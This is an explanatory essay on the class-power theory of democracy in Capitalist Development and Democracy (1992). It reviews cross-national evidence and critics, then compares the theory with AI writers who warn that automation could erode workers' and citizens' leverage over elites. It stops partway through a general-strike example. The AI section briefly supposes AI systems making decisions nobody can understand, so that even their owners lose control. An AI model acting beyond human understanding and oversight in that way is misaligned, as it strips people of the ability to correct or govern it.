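# Working-class power and democratization: Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens applied to AI

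## How the 1992 book explains democracy through class power

In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), the social scientists Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John D. Stephens compare how countries became democratic over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, covering today's rich democracies, Latin America and the Caribbean. They conclude that capitalism tends to bring democracy because it weakens large landowners and lets workers organize, and that business owners seldom led the push for democracy. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make a related argument that if machines do the work, ordinary people will lose the bargaining power that democracy depends on. How far the book supports them depends on what its authors claimed, and on separating the question of how people won democracy from the question of what keeps it in place.

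### A correlation in need of an explanation

When Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens began their work, two bodies of research seemed to conflict. Statisticians who compared many countries kept finding that richer ones were more often democratic. Historians and regional specialists, who studied a few countries closely, found capitalism under many kinds of regime, including dictatorships. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, for example, described Latin American business owners as partners of the military in ending democracy in the late 1960s and the 1970s. If economic development brings democracy, it is unclear why factory owners so often opposed it.

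*The Impact of Economic Development on Democracy* (Huber, Rueschemeyer and Stephens, 1993) calls the statistical association between development and democracy "sturdy (though not perfect)" and concludes that development causes democracy. (Huber is listed as Evelyne Huber Stephens on the 1992 title page.) But a correlation cannot show which of the many things that come with wealth is responsible. To find out, the three researchers used analytic induction, in which researchers build an explanation from a few cases, try it on further cases and revise it where it fails.

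Scholars had already explained democracy in several ways before the 1992 book. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that modernization as a whole favors democracy, through a larger middle class and the attitudes that come with education. He saw industrialization, urbanization, wealth and education as "so closely interrelated as to form one common factor", a phrase quoted in *Income and Democracy* (2009). In 1966 the historical sociologist Barrington Moore gave the main role to the bourgeoisie, the owners of industrial and commercial capital, writing "no bourgeoisie, no democracy". As Eva Bellin explains his reasoning in *Contingent Democrats*, capitalists ran into feudal barriers that the absolutist state maintained, and used their growing wealth to create parliaments and bring the state under parliamentary control. Bellin contrasts this view with a second school,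 which credits the working class and includes the Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn, who wrote in 1977. Bellin also places the 1992 book in this school.

*Income and Democracy* classifies the book differently, grouping it with Lipset among works that treat higher income as a cause of democracy. Both classifications are fair, because Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens accepted Lipset's correlation but explained it differently. In their account, wealth matters because it changes the relative strength of classes. Lipset later moved some way toward their view. In an essay reissued as *Social Requisites Revisited* (2020), he still credited markets and the middle class with restraining the state and promoting the rule of law, but wrote that it was workers, especially in the West, who demanded wider voting rights, citing both Therborn and the 1992 book.

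### What counts as democracy

Huber and Stephens looked back on the book thirty years later in *Capitalism and Democracy, Revisited* (2022), an issue of the political science newsletter Democracy and Autocracy. They restate its aim, which was to explain how full democracy comes about, breaks down and lasts. They define full democracy as free and fair elections with universal male suffrage, a government responsible to the elected representatives, and freedom of expression and association. A country can therefore qualify before women have the vote. Stephens (2005), in *Democratization and social policy development in advanced capitalist societies*, gives the same definition but writes "universal suffrage" without "male", which is a stricter test if taken literally. Therborn, in *The Rule of Capital and the Rise of Democracy*, explicitly required an electorate of all adults, with votes of equal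 weight.

Lipset used a looser standard of democracy. In the same issue of Democracy and Autocracy, the political theorist John Medearis traces it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw democracy as competition among elites for the people's votes. That definition allowed Lipset to count many countries of the late 1950s as democracies despite serious restrictions on voting and civil liberties.

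Which class gets credit for democracy depends partly on how democracy is defined. The bourgeoisie wanted, and often fought for, a parliament that answered to property owners. If that counts as democracy, Moore has a strong case. If democracy also requires a vote for men without property, the decisive step came later and other people took it. Therborn made this point against Moore, arguing that in virtually every country democracy arrived long after the great bourgeois revolutions. Moore and the labor school therefore disagree less than they seem to, since each explains a different stage. *Capitalist Development and Democracy* is mainly about the later one.

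Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens started from the premise that "democracy is above all a matter of power". Huber and Stephens still regard this as the book's most fundamental point. A constitution alone does little to make a country democratic, because democracy means sharing power, and people who hold power share it when others are strong enough to make them. Democratization primarily means making people more politically equal, so explaining it requires studying what makes the weaker side stronger.

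### Three clusters of power

Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens sorted the relevant kinds of power into three clusters. The most important part of the first is the balance of class power, or the relative ability of classes to get their way in politics. The main contestants are large landowners, the bourgeoisie, the middle classes, and workers and small farmers. The book uses the term "subordinate classes" for the groups outside the dominant landowning and capital-owning classes.

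The second cluster concerns the state and its relation to society. Mazzuca (2010) describes two long-standing traditions in the study of regimes, one starting from capitalist development and class conflict, the other from the growth of the territorial state and its concentrated means of coercion. Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens belong to the first tradition but adopted much of the second. They held that democracy is possible only after a state has consolidated its power. After that, the state can still hinder democracy by having too little or too much independence from society. If landowners or business owners control the state, they will use it to repress everyone else. A state that answers to nobody at home, such as one run by a military with foreign backing, is no better. Democracy also requires public office to be kept separate from the private interests of whoever holds it.

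The third cluster is relations between countries, which Stephens describes as shaping the other two balances. Defeat in war weakened authoritarian elites, which gave their opponents an opening. Countries on the edge of the world economy industrialized late and kept exporting raw materials, so their landowners stayed strong and their working classes stayed small. Foreign intervention could also shift the balance, as when the United States covertly split Latin American labor movements during the Cold War.

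### From the factory to the vote

The class mechanism starts with large landowners, who hold most of the wealth in a farming society and the political power that goes with it. As industry and cities grow, land becomes a smaller part of the economy, and landowners lose both economic and political power, whether or not anyone intends it.

The same growth also makes it easier for the working and middle classes to organize. Rural laborers live scattered, often watched by the landlord who employs them, and many cannot read. They may revolt, but they struggle to build lasting organizations. A factory brings together hundreds of people with the same employer and the same complaints, and a city houses them a few streets apart. Literacy and better transport help too, particularly in organizing the middle classes. Stephens says that the working and middle classes gained a capacity for self-organization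 that no earlier subordinate class had.

Organized workers were usually too few or too weak to win democracy by themselves. They needed allies among small farmers or parts of the middle class, and they formed these alliances through coalitions of political parties linked to workers', farmers' or middle-class organizations. In the final step, as Huber and colleagues describe it, such a coalition made it harder for elites to keep the majority out of politics. How much harder depended on the relative strength of the two sides, so even a large labor movement could lose to strong landowners.

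Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens emphasize organization. In Huber and Stephens's summary, industry matters because it concentrates workers in factories and cities. Labor leverage, the power people have because others need their work and would suffer if it stopped, is not a separate step in the book's argument. It is probably assumed, since few governments would have feared a union that employers could ignore. But the book is more about who could form lasting organizations, and with whom they allied, than about strikes.

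### Why landowners resisted most, and the bourgeoisie at the end

Whether landowners opposed democracy depended on how they got the work done, not just on how much land they owned. Families that farmed their own fields had little to fear from the vote, and where small and medium farmers owned most of the land, as in Norway and Switzerland, democracy came with little help from workers. Other landowners ran their estates on a large supply of cheap labor, and their profits depended on laborers who could not bargain and had nowhere better to go. If those laborers gained the vote and the right to organize, they could form unions, push up wages, and elect a government that might divide the estate among them. Democratization therefore threatened these landowners' labor supply and their whole way of living. Huber and Stephens name Germany, Italy and Spain as countries where such landowners resisted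 democratization and later worked to undermine democratic governments.

In that issue, the sociologist Ricarda Hammer gives a colonial example of the same connection. After emancipation, many Black people in the French and British empires were reluctant to keep working on the plantations. Colonial administrators took this as evidence that they were immoral and not ready for civil and political rights.

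In the book's account, plantation and estate owners denied their workers rights because they needed the labor so badly. An elite's need for labor gives workers bargaining power if they can organize, but it also gives the elite a reason to stop them from organizing. Which effect is stronger depends on the rest of the balance of power.

The bourgeoisie had a more mixed record. Its members wanted a share of power for themselves, and by insisting on parliamentary control of the state they helped to build the institutions that everyone else later entered, which Stephens counts as an important contribution. But once the question became whether people without property should vote, they tended to side with democracy's opponents whenever their interests seemed at risk. Therborn recounts that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most bourgeois opinion held that democracy and private property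 could not coexist, because a majority without property would use its votes against those who had it. Even the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for entrepreneurs, merchants and bankers. In Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens's own summary, capitalism "creates democratic pressures in spite of capitalists, not because of them", a line that appears in the introduction to *Without Workers, We Wouldn't Have Democracy*, an interview with Huber (2019).

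### How a class comes to act, and what the authors claim for workers

Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens did not think that building enough factories would by itself lead to democracy, because of how they understood class. They borrowed the philosopher Jon Elster's definition of a class as a group of people who have to engage in the same activities to make the best use of what they own. People who own only their ability to work, for example, have to look for jobs. The economy puts people into similar positions, but it does not determine what they think about their position or whom they follow. That depends on class formation, the historical process by which people in a similar position come to share an identity, form organizations and act collectively. Huber and Stephens insist that "there is nothing automatic about it".

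Organizers' ideas shaped what workers came to want. In Europe the organizers were mostly socialists, who competed with Christian Democrats and anarchists. In Latin America socialists and anarchists often had to compete with charismatic leaders who were building a personal following. Where such a leader reached workers first, as Juan Perón did in Argentina, loyalty to him could replace a political program. Two countries with equally large factory workforces could therefore end up with quite different labor movements.

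Huber and Stephens see this as the main difference between their book and later economic models of democratization, such as those of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) and of Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014). In those models, people's preferences follow from their economic position. In the simplest case, a person with a below-average income gains if the majority can tax the rich, and so prefers democracy, while a rich person prefers to avoid it. This helps greatly in making precise predictions, but it leaves out how millions of people with the same interest come to act together, which Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens thought was most of what needed explaining. Their approach is harder to test. If a working class fails to press for democracy, one can always say that it formed differently, and that explanation is only as good as the historical evidence for how it formed.

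In the book's best-known sentence, Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens called the working class "the most consistently pro-democratic force". Huber and Stephens explain that the claim is comparative, meaning that workers supported democracy more consistently than the middle classes did but were "not invariably pro-democratic". One labor movement that followed an authoritarian leader therefore does not refute the claim, though a general pattern of the middle classes supporting democracy more consistently than workers would.

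Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens did not claim that workers brought about democracy alone. In most of Latin America the working class was too small to lead, so the middle classes did. They fought mainly for their own political inclusion and pushed for everyone's only where there was a strong labor movement. Kurzman and Leahey, in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, summarize the book as arguing that working-class efforts for democracy vary with the international situation and the level of capitalist development.

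## Evidence that workers won democracy, and the critics

Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens claimed that workers supported democracy more consistently than other classes. Testing that claim requires comparing many countries. They compared national histories, and later researchers used statistics covering more than a hundred countries. Critics mainly object that elites often extended the vote for their own reasons, sometimes to workers who had hardly asked for it.

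### The country comparisons

Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens called the organized working class "a key actor in the development of full democracy almost everywhere". The political scientists Collier and Mahoney quote and dispute this judgment in *Labor and Democratization* (1995). The clearest supporting cases are in Western Europe. In Sweden, for example, unions and labor-based parties demanded the vote, workers protested in large numbers, and the other parties gave way in 1918.

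The farming democracies of Switzerland, Norway, and the American North and West are exceptions to the claim about workers but fit the claim about landowners. Switzerland gave men the vote nationally in 1848, when, according to the book, it had no industrial labor organization.

In Germany, Italy and Spain, by contrast, landowners resisted democratization and later undermined it. Shortly before the First World War, legislators in Prussia, the largest German state, voted down a bill to make its suffrage rules democratic (Ziblatt 2008).

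In Latin America, a few families owned so much land that workers had hardly any independent farmers to ally with. Some governments, notably in Brazil and Mexico, also organized the unions themselves, which left workers less able to act on their own. The middle classes led the push for democracy in most of the region, but they sought votes for everyone only where the labor movement was strong. This is probably the book's most useful comparison for judging what labor added, because the leading class was mostly the same while labor's strength varied.

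Foreign power also mattered more there. In Democracy and Autocracy, Huber and Stephens write that American invasions of Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century left behind National Guards, which dictators such as the Somozas in Nicaragua used to stay in power. Later the United States helped undermine or overthrow elected reformers, including Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala in 1954 and Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973.

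Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens used analytic induction, adjusting their explanation to fit these countries as they studied them, so a stricter test needs data they did not use.

### Tests on many countries

In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, the political scientists Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) compared how often democratization followed mass movements dominated by different groups, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, rural laborers, or an ethnic or religious group. They covered the major movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democratization followed movements dominated by industrial workers more often than any other kind, and clearly more often than it occurred without a mass movement. Middle-class movements also tended to precede democratization, but the evidence was weaker. Peasant movements rarely led to democracy.

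Dahlum and colleagues think workers did well because they could coordinate through unions, social democratic parties and labor networks abroad. Alternatively, workers may tend to rise up when a government is already failing, in which case the movement would get credit for a collapse that was coming anyway. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, tests whether its results hold after accounting for the fact that opposition movements do not arise at random, and with different measures, periods and regions. The result for industrial workers was particularly robust.

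The argument that workers won democracy may describe the past better than the present. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) found that for most of the twentieth century, mass mobilization raised the likelihood that a country's leader would lose power. After 2010, the association was no longer distinguishable from zero.

For *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), Sam van Noort collected figures on manufacturing employment in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015, measuring the size of the industrial workforce instead of counting protests. All the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia became democratic when about 25% of their workforce was in manufacturing, and "virtually no other country" reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy. The word "eventually" makes this claim hard to refute, since a dictatorship above 25% may not have changed yet.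 Manufacturing employment is associated with both becoming and staying democratic, even when van Noort compares each country with its own past, removes trends common to all countries, and accounts for income and inequality.

The sociologist Adaner Usmani used a broader measure, the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019) summarizes Usmani's results from dozens of countries over about 150 years. The quality of democracy rose as that share grew, and a strong landlord class was one of the main obstacles. The employment share and landlord strength were the two most consistent predictors of democracy, ahead of education, inequality and having democratic neighbors.

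Usmani explains workers' success differently from the 1992 book. Usmani argues that governments depend on a healthy economy for revenue, so they defer to people who can damage it. Investors can do so individually by withholding their money, but workers have to act together, and they are most effective where they hold key jobs, have scarce skills or work in large groups. Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens did not emphasize this power, called labor leverage. We cannot tell from the employment figures whether leverage or organization contributed more, because a country with many miners and railway workers has both more people who can easily form a union and more people whose strikes do economic damage.

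The best evidence that industry causes democracy comes from Norway. In *Essays on the Political Economy of Democratization and Democratic Backsliding*, van Noort studies the arrival of hydroelectric power there in 1892. Districts whose geography suited hydropower industrialized faster, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Van Noort found that industrialization tended to increase support for a wider vote among members of parliament, based on their votes on suffrage bills between 1891 and 1906. Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens treated Norway as one of the exceptions to their argument and gave farmers most of the credit for democracy there, so they may have underrated the role of industry.

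### Did elites give the vote away?

Collier and Mahoney studied eleven countries that took the last step to democracy between 1848 and 1931, and grouped them by who brought that step about.

| Pattern | Who drove the last step | Labor's part | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before labor | Competing elites | None, as there was hardly a working class | Switzerland 1848, Denmark 1848, Chile 1874 |
| Competition for votes | Politicians looking for new supporters | None, or divided over how to respond | England 1867 and 1884, Italy 1912, Uruguay 1919 |
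| Middle-class pressure | Excluded middle-class groups | Mostly hostile or indifferent, except in France | France 1848 and 1875, Argentina 1912, Spain 1931 |
| Joint project | Labor-based parties and their allies | Demanded democracy | Norway 1898, Denmark 1915, Sweden 1918 |

Denmark appears twice because the king kept control of a quarter of the seats in the legislature after 1848.

In England the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli sponsored the Reform Act of 1867, which gave the vote to roughly two-thirds of working-class men. He expected many of them to vote Conservative and wanted to act before the Liberals did. Demonstrations had taken place, but historians whom Collier and Mahoney cite doubt that they influenced Disraeli much. In 1874 many workers voted Conservative, and the party won its first clear victory in thirty-three years.

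The Italian prime minister Giovanni Giolitti expanded the electorate from three million to eight and a half million in 1912, hoping for support after invading Libya. Socialists disagreed about whether to welcome this. Gaetano Salvemini thought the people had to win the vote for themselves, while Filippo Turati was willing to accept it from Giolitti or even from the Pope.

Chile fits poorly with the other half of the book's argument, because conservative landowners there sponsored the 1874 reform that widened the suffrage. They expected peasants to vote as their landlords wished, which would help conservatives take the state back from liberal officials. Estate owners could evidently tolerate a wide suffrage as long as they controlled the voters.

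Part of this disagreement is about dates. Collier and Mahoney count England as democratic from 1884 at the latest, whereas Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens wait until 1918, when all men could vote. The gap is almost a century for Chile, which the book counts as democratic only from 1970, when the country dropped its literacy test for voting. A later date gives a labor movement more time to contribute to democratization. The choice of countries matters too. Collier and Mahoney leave out Belgium, where the workers' party called general strikes for the vote, though they say their study is not a direct test of the book. A defender of the book could add that Disraeli and Giolitti competed for workers' support only because industry had created so many workers.

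These replies support only part of the claim. Even if France in 1848 counts as a success for labor, workers played a major part in only four of the eleven countries, so "almost everywhere" is too strong for the early transitions.

### Conceding the vote to avoid a revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, offer a theory of why an elite would give up power without losing a revolution, and apply it to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Suppose that the poor can seriously threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten. In that year the rich will promise to share their wealth, but they will have no reason to keep the promise in the other nine, and the poor know it. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is harder to take back and lets the poor set taxes even in years when they pose no serious threat.

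In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, if the poor could threaten revolt nearly every year, the rich would have to keep paying them, and so could buy peace without giving up power. A permanently strong labor movement may therefore get the vote later than one that is strong only now and then, whereas in Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens's 1992 book more strength simply helps. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Germany, where labor was strong and democracy came late. Adam Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), replies that Germany had broad male suffrage from unification in 1871, so the two have to argue that the vote there was ineffective.

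Usmani rejects the emphasis on revolt, arguing that workers won concessions through their everyday ability to interrupt production. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is still less of a challenge to the book than it may seem, because if the rich gave way out of fear of the poor, then pressure from below mattered even where elites passed the law.

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico offer a rival explanation in which elites extend the vote without being threatened. When few people vote, politicians win by handing out favors to particular members of the elite. A larger electorate makes favors a poor strategy and pushes politicians toward programs that benefit many people. If those programs are valuable enough, most of the elite gain from letting others vote. Lizzeri and Persico argue that public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain fit this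 account.

Przeworski tested these explanations against records of suffrage rules around the world since representative institutions began, using strikes, riots and demonstrations as signs of a threat. He found that in general the poorer classes "fought their way into the representative institutions". The size of the army made no difference, although it should have if governments gave men the vote to make them fight.

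A country's own unrest is an imperfect measure of the threat of revolution, since talk of reform can itself cause protests. In *Workers of the world, unite!*, Aidt and Jensen instead looked at revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which frighten a government but don't result from its own plans. They found robust evidence that such threats led to wider suffrage in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform.

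Lizzeri and Persico may still be right about Britain, which is also one of Collier and Mahoney's clearest cases of reform from above. But the statistical evidence across many countries favors pressure from below as the explanation for democratization.

### Recent transitions

The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2016) studied regime changes between 1980 and 2008 and found that incumbents began 40–45% of the transitions to democracy because of conflict among elites, pressure from abroad, or both, rather than pressure from below. Huber and Stephens accept this figure. They add that repression and the loss of industrial and public-sector jobs had weakened unions in Latin America, so organized labor did not play a major role in the region's latest transitions, except arguably in Brazil.

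Collier and Mahoney give labor more credit than Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens do. They looked at seven transitions to democracy between 1976 and 1989, in Portugal, Spain, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Chile. In all seven, the working class was an important part of the opposition and explicitly demanded democracy. In some, its protests destabilized the dictatorship by helping to make the country ungovernable. Collier and Mahoney argue that other scholars had missed this because they concentrated on negotiations between leaders.

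Haggard and Kaufman's figure also implies that pressure from below mattered in more than half of the transitions they studied. But pressure from below includes more than labor. Huber and Stephens mention middle-class human rights groups and movements of the poor and of minorities. For this period, the evidence supports a role for organized workers in many countries, but not a leading role in most.

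### When workers hold back

Eva Bellin, in *Contingent Democrats*, asks why unions campaigned for democracy in South Korea, Chile and Zambia but were much less enthusiastic in Mexico, Tunisia and Egypt. Bellin argues that workers defend their material interests, which democracy does not always serve. Economic growth does not explain the difference, since Korea's unions campaigned during a boom and Zambia's during a collapse.

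Bellin argues that unions' support for democracy depends on two things. The first is how much they rely on the government's favor for their legal position and income, because a union that depends on official support risks losing it by joining the opposition. The second is how privileged organized workers are compared with everyone else. In a poor country, people with protected factory jobs may be much better off than peasants and street traders, and may have little to gain from majority rule. Unions that are both dependent on the government and privileged keep their distance from democracy, while those that are neither tend to fight for it. The theory makes no prediction for unions that are only one of the two. Bellin acknowledges that a handful of chosen cases can make the theory plausible but cannot prove it.

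Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens could accept most of this, since they stressed that what workers want depends on who organized them. Bellin also says that their book, read carefully, makes a more nuanced argument than the usual summary. But with this amendment, an observer can no longer predict what the working class will do from its size without also knowing its unions' relationship with the government.

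That relationship can also change. Tunisia was one of Bellin's reluctant cases in 2000. Yet according to *Pillars of Protest*, a research review for Norway's development agency, Norad, Tunisia's unions help explain why its uprising succeeded in 2011 when Egypt's did not. The unions organized protests day after day in different places and industries, while Egyptian activists relied on the crowds at Friday prayers, which were large but soon went home.

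East Asia raises a similar difficulty. In the same issue of Democracy and Autocracy, Yoshinori Nishizaki and Christopher Carothers contend that East Asia's workers have not been the most consistent supporters of democracy. Bellin's account of Korean unions suggests otherwise, although Korean industrialists had also come to support democracy by the mid-1980s. Van Noort finds that South Korea and Taiwan democratized at about the same level of manufacturing employment as Western countries, and that China has never reached that level. This makes East Asia look less exceptional, but it does not fully answer Nishizaki and Carothers, because factory employment can predict when a country becomes democratic even if students or the middle class lead the movement.

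### Women, race and empire

Because the book requires only male suffrage for full democracy, Switzerland can qualify from 1848, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Acemoglu and Robinson also exclude women's suffrage from their theory, arguing that women's votes have no major effect on redistribution between rich and poor. Przeworski finds that women's suffrage resulted from competition between parties. Once poorer men could vote and had their own parties, those parties supported or resisted votes for women depending on whether it would help them in elections. Theories of class conflict therefore explain how roughly half of the adult population got the vote. If full democracy required suffrage for all adults, many countries would qualify later, and party competition would deserve more of the credit.

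Ricarda Hammer objects that the European countries that widened the suffrage in the nineteenth century were empires rather than nation-states. Comparing Britain with France as separate nations leaves out most of the people they ruled. If those people are counted, neither country was near universal suffrage when its male workers got the vote.

Exclusion by race and legal status was also common within national borders. Buenos Aires introduced "universal" suffrage in 1821, but only for free men, and about 12% of the population was not free. Przeworski's worldwide records include 623 years of suffrage rules that excluded slaves and 364 that excluded particular ethnic groups. The records omit the United States, where the states set their own rules.

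The book's argument about landowners also applies to colonial planters, but it does less to explain why European workers who had won the vote at home rarely won it for other subjects of their empires.

The evidence, which mainly concerns votes for men, therefore supports a strong tendency for working-class power to bring democracy. Countries were more likely to become democratic as their industrial workforce grew and their large landowners weakened, and movements led by industrial workers succeeded more often than others. But farmers, middle-class parties and calculating politicians also brought democracy to countries where labor was weak, divided or barely existed.

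## What AI writers say happens when labor is no longer needed

The political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk made an early version of the AI argument in *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016). They argued that rich people accept democracy when they lose little by it and would lose a lot by suppressing it. Automation would change both conditions. As inequality grew, more voters would want redistribution, while drones and surveillance software would make repression cheaper. Unrest would also do less damage, because machines would keep running during it. Drutman and Mounk concluded that for the first time in history most people would be "dispensable" to the rich.

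Drutman and Mounk expected democracy to fail because the middle class would disappear, and they quoted Barrington Moore's line about the bourgeoisie in support. But if the bourgeoisie means the owners of capital, as it does in the 1992 book, it is the group they expected to turn against democracy. Later writers put less weight on the middle class and more on what governments and companies need from people.

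### Governments that can do without their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. It describes two things that keep institutions working in people's interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whether or not anyone intends it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second matters more, and that we overlook it because every society so far has had it.

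For governments, this means state dependence, a government's need for its citizens' taxes, work, military service and compliance. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed how much tax collection depends on people's willingness to pay. They contrast such governments with the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil, so it has little need to tax its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

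AI could make other governments more like rentier states. If AI systems do most of the work, governments will get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a government falls, but automated weapons and surveillance would leave fewer people who could refuse. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may no longer understand it well enough to challenge it. Elections could continue while voters gradually lose influence over what the government does. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each state has reason to adopt AI if its rivals do.

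Kulveit and colleagues warn that one obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state at the same time as it stopped depending on them.

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by looking at where powerful actors get their income. The curse is the loss of these actors' incentive to invest in people once AI produces that income. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that builds a school today gets some of the money back when the graduates pay tax. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, it would get little of that money back. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue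 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a large rise would suggest that the curse had begun.

The two accounts differ over who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to go to people who already own a lot of capital, since they will be able to buy work that once required hiring talented people. Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens would recognize this as a shift in the balance of class power. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which even the owners lose control, because AI systems make the decisions in ways nobody can understand.

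A state's dependence on its people better explains why governments build schools than why they hold elections. Dictatorships also need workers, taxes and soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and many have met those needs by force. The estate owners in the 1992 book fought democracy because they badly needed their laborers. So being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate, which usually takes organization.

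### Democracy as something rulers needed

In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews theories of why democracy arose and lasted, and asks which of the conditions that supported it would disappear with automation. The review concentrates on transitions that rulers began or supported, partly because von Knebel considers them more common and more durable than revolutions. These transitions raise the question of why an elite would give up power.

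Von Knebel finds three main reasons. Economic growth reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from the taxes voters might impose. Rulers needed mass armies, which were easier to raise if soldiers had political rights. Industry also needed educated workers, which made schools and other public spending more attractive to the people who paid for them. The political scientist Carles Boix similarly argues in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that the chances of democracy depend on which skills capital needs from workers.

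Automation could undo all three. Ownership of AI may be highly concentrated, drones may replace conscripts, and companies may need only a few experts. Von Knebel adds that democracies have lasted partly because they handle information better than dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process all the information needed to run an economy, but a future dictatorship with AI might. Von Knebel thinks democracy is more likely to lose this advantage than any other.

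Von Knebel describes elites letting people into politics because those people were useful. This is nearly the opposite of the account in *Capitalist Development and Democracy*, in which people organized until elites could no longer keep them out. The choice of cases explains some of the difference, since anyone who studies transitions begun by rulers will mostly find the rulers' reasons for starting them.

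Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, noting that countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government has to fear from its people. Studies of strikes, riots and revolutions by Przeworski and by Aidt and Jensen support the role of threats from below, but give only mixed support to the idea that rulers traded votes for soldiers.

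AI's effect on democracy depends on which explanation is right. If elites shared power because they needed people, AI that ends this need directly removes their reason to share it. If people won power by organizing, AI threatens democracy only to the extent that it stops them from organizing or makes their organizations easier to ignore.

### Factories, cities and strikes

The argument closest to the book's is in *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a major topic. The post suggests that industrialization gave ordinary citizens unusual power. Industrialization brought workers together in cities and in organizations that the economy relied on, which made unions, protests and strikes more effective. Governments also came to rely on the same people for taxes and military service.

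The post treats deepfakes and automated propaganda as lesser dangers because they leave the balance of power largely unchanged. AI could change that balance through cheaper surveillance, production that needs few workers, and autonomous weapons. Parties, courts and civic groups developed in industrial societies, and the author warns against assuming that they will work the same way once power is distributed differently.

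The part of the post about factories and cities closely resembles the argument of Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens, but the post does not mention them. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor von Knebel cites the 1992 book, although von Knebel's references include van Noort's *Industrialization and Democracy*. Drago and Laine take their history largely from research on resource-rich states and from the historian Ian Morris, who argued that new technologies change a society's structure and values. Readers who connect the AI argument to the book are therefore making that link themselves, and if the book does not support the argument, these writers have not misused it.

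### Four sources of popular power

AI writers base their arguments on at least four sources of popular power: organization, strikes, the state's dependence on the people, and revolt. AI would affect each differently.

Rueschemeyer, Stephens and Stephens put the most emphasis on organization, and among the AI writers only the LessWrong post gives it similar weight. AI would weaken organization indirectly. If offices and factories empty out, people lose the shared workplaces that made organizing easier. Surveillance could also help a government find organizers early. The post cites a 2019 index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance. Still, people can organize without a shared workplace, as Norwegian and Swiss farmers did.

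Strikes depend on labor leverage. Usmani's explanation of democracy and the LessWrong post both rely on strikes, and Kulveit and colleagues mention them briefly. AI threatens strikes most directly, because they work only if the employer cannot easily get the work done some other way.

The state's dependence on its people for revenue and soldiers is central to the arguments of Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine, and von Knebel. This dependence can benefit even people who never organize. A government that wants more taxpayers, for example, may build schools without anyone demanding them. AI would weaken this dependence as soon as the government could get revenue and soldiers elsewhere, even if every union survived.

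Revolt is the last resort in several of these accounts, and it was the main threat in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Most of the AI writers expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolt harder. Von Knebel suggests that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the government, which would keep rulers afraid of their people but would also arm terrorists. AI's effect on revolt will depend on who can get the weapons, as it did with earlier technologies. Drago and Laine note that bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later armed much larger armies, and power became less concentrated.

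These sources of power also support one another. Workers' wages pay for their unions, and people listen to a union that can stop production when they would ignore a club of the same size. But workers can lose one source without losing the rest. People whose work nobody needs could still form a party and win an election, if the government still holds elections and respects the result.

### A general strike when AI can do the work

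Suppose workers call a general strike for the right to vote, as Belgian workers did, and each striker normally earns $200 a day. If nobody else can do the work, employers lose everything the strikers would have produced, and the government loses the tax on it. After a few weeks, business owners may decide they would rather let workers vote than keep losing money, and urge the government to give in.

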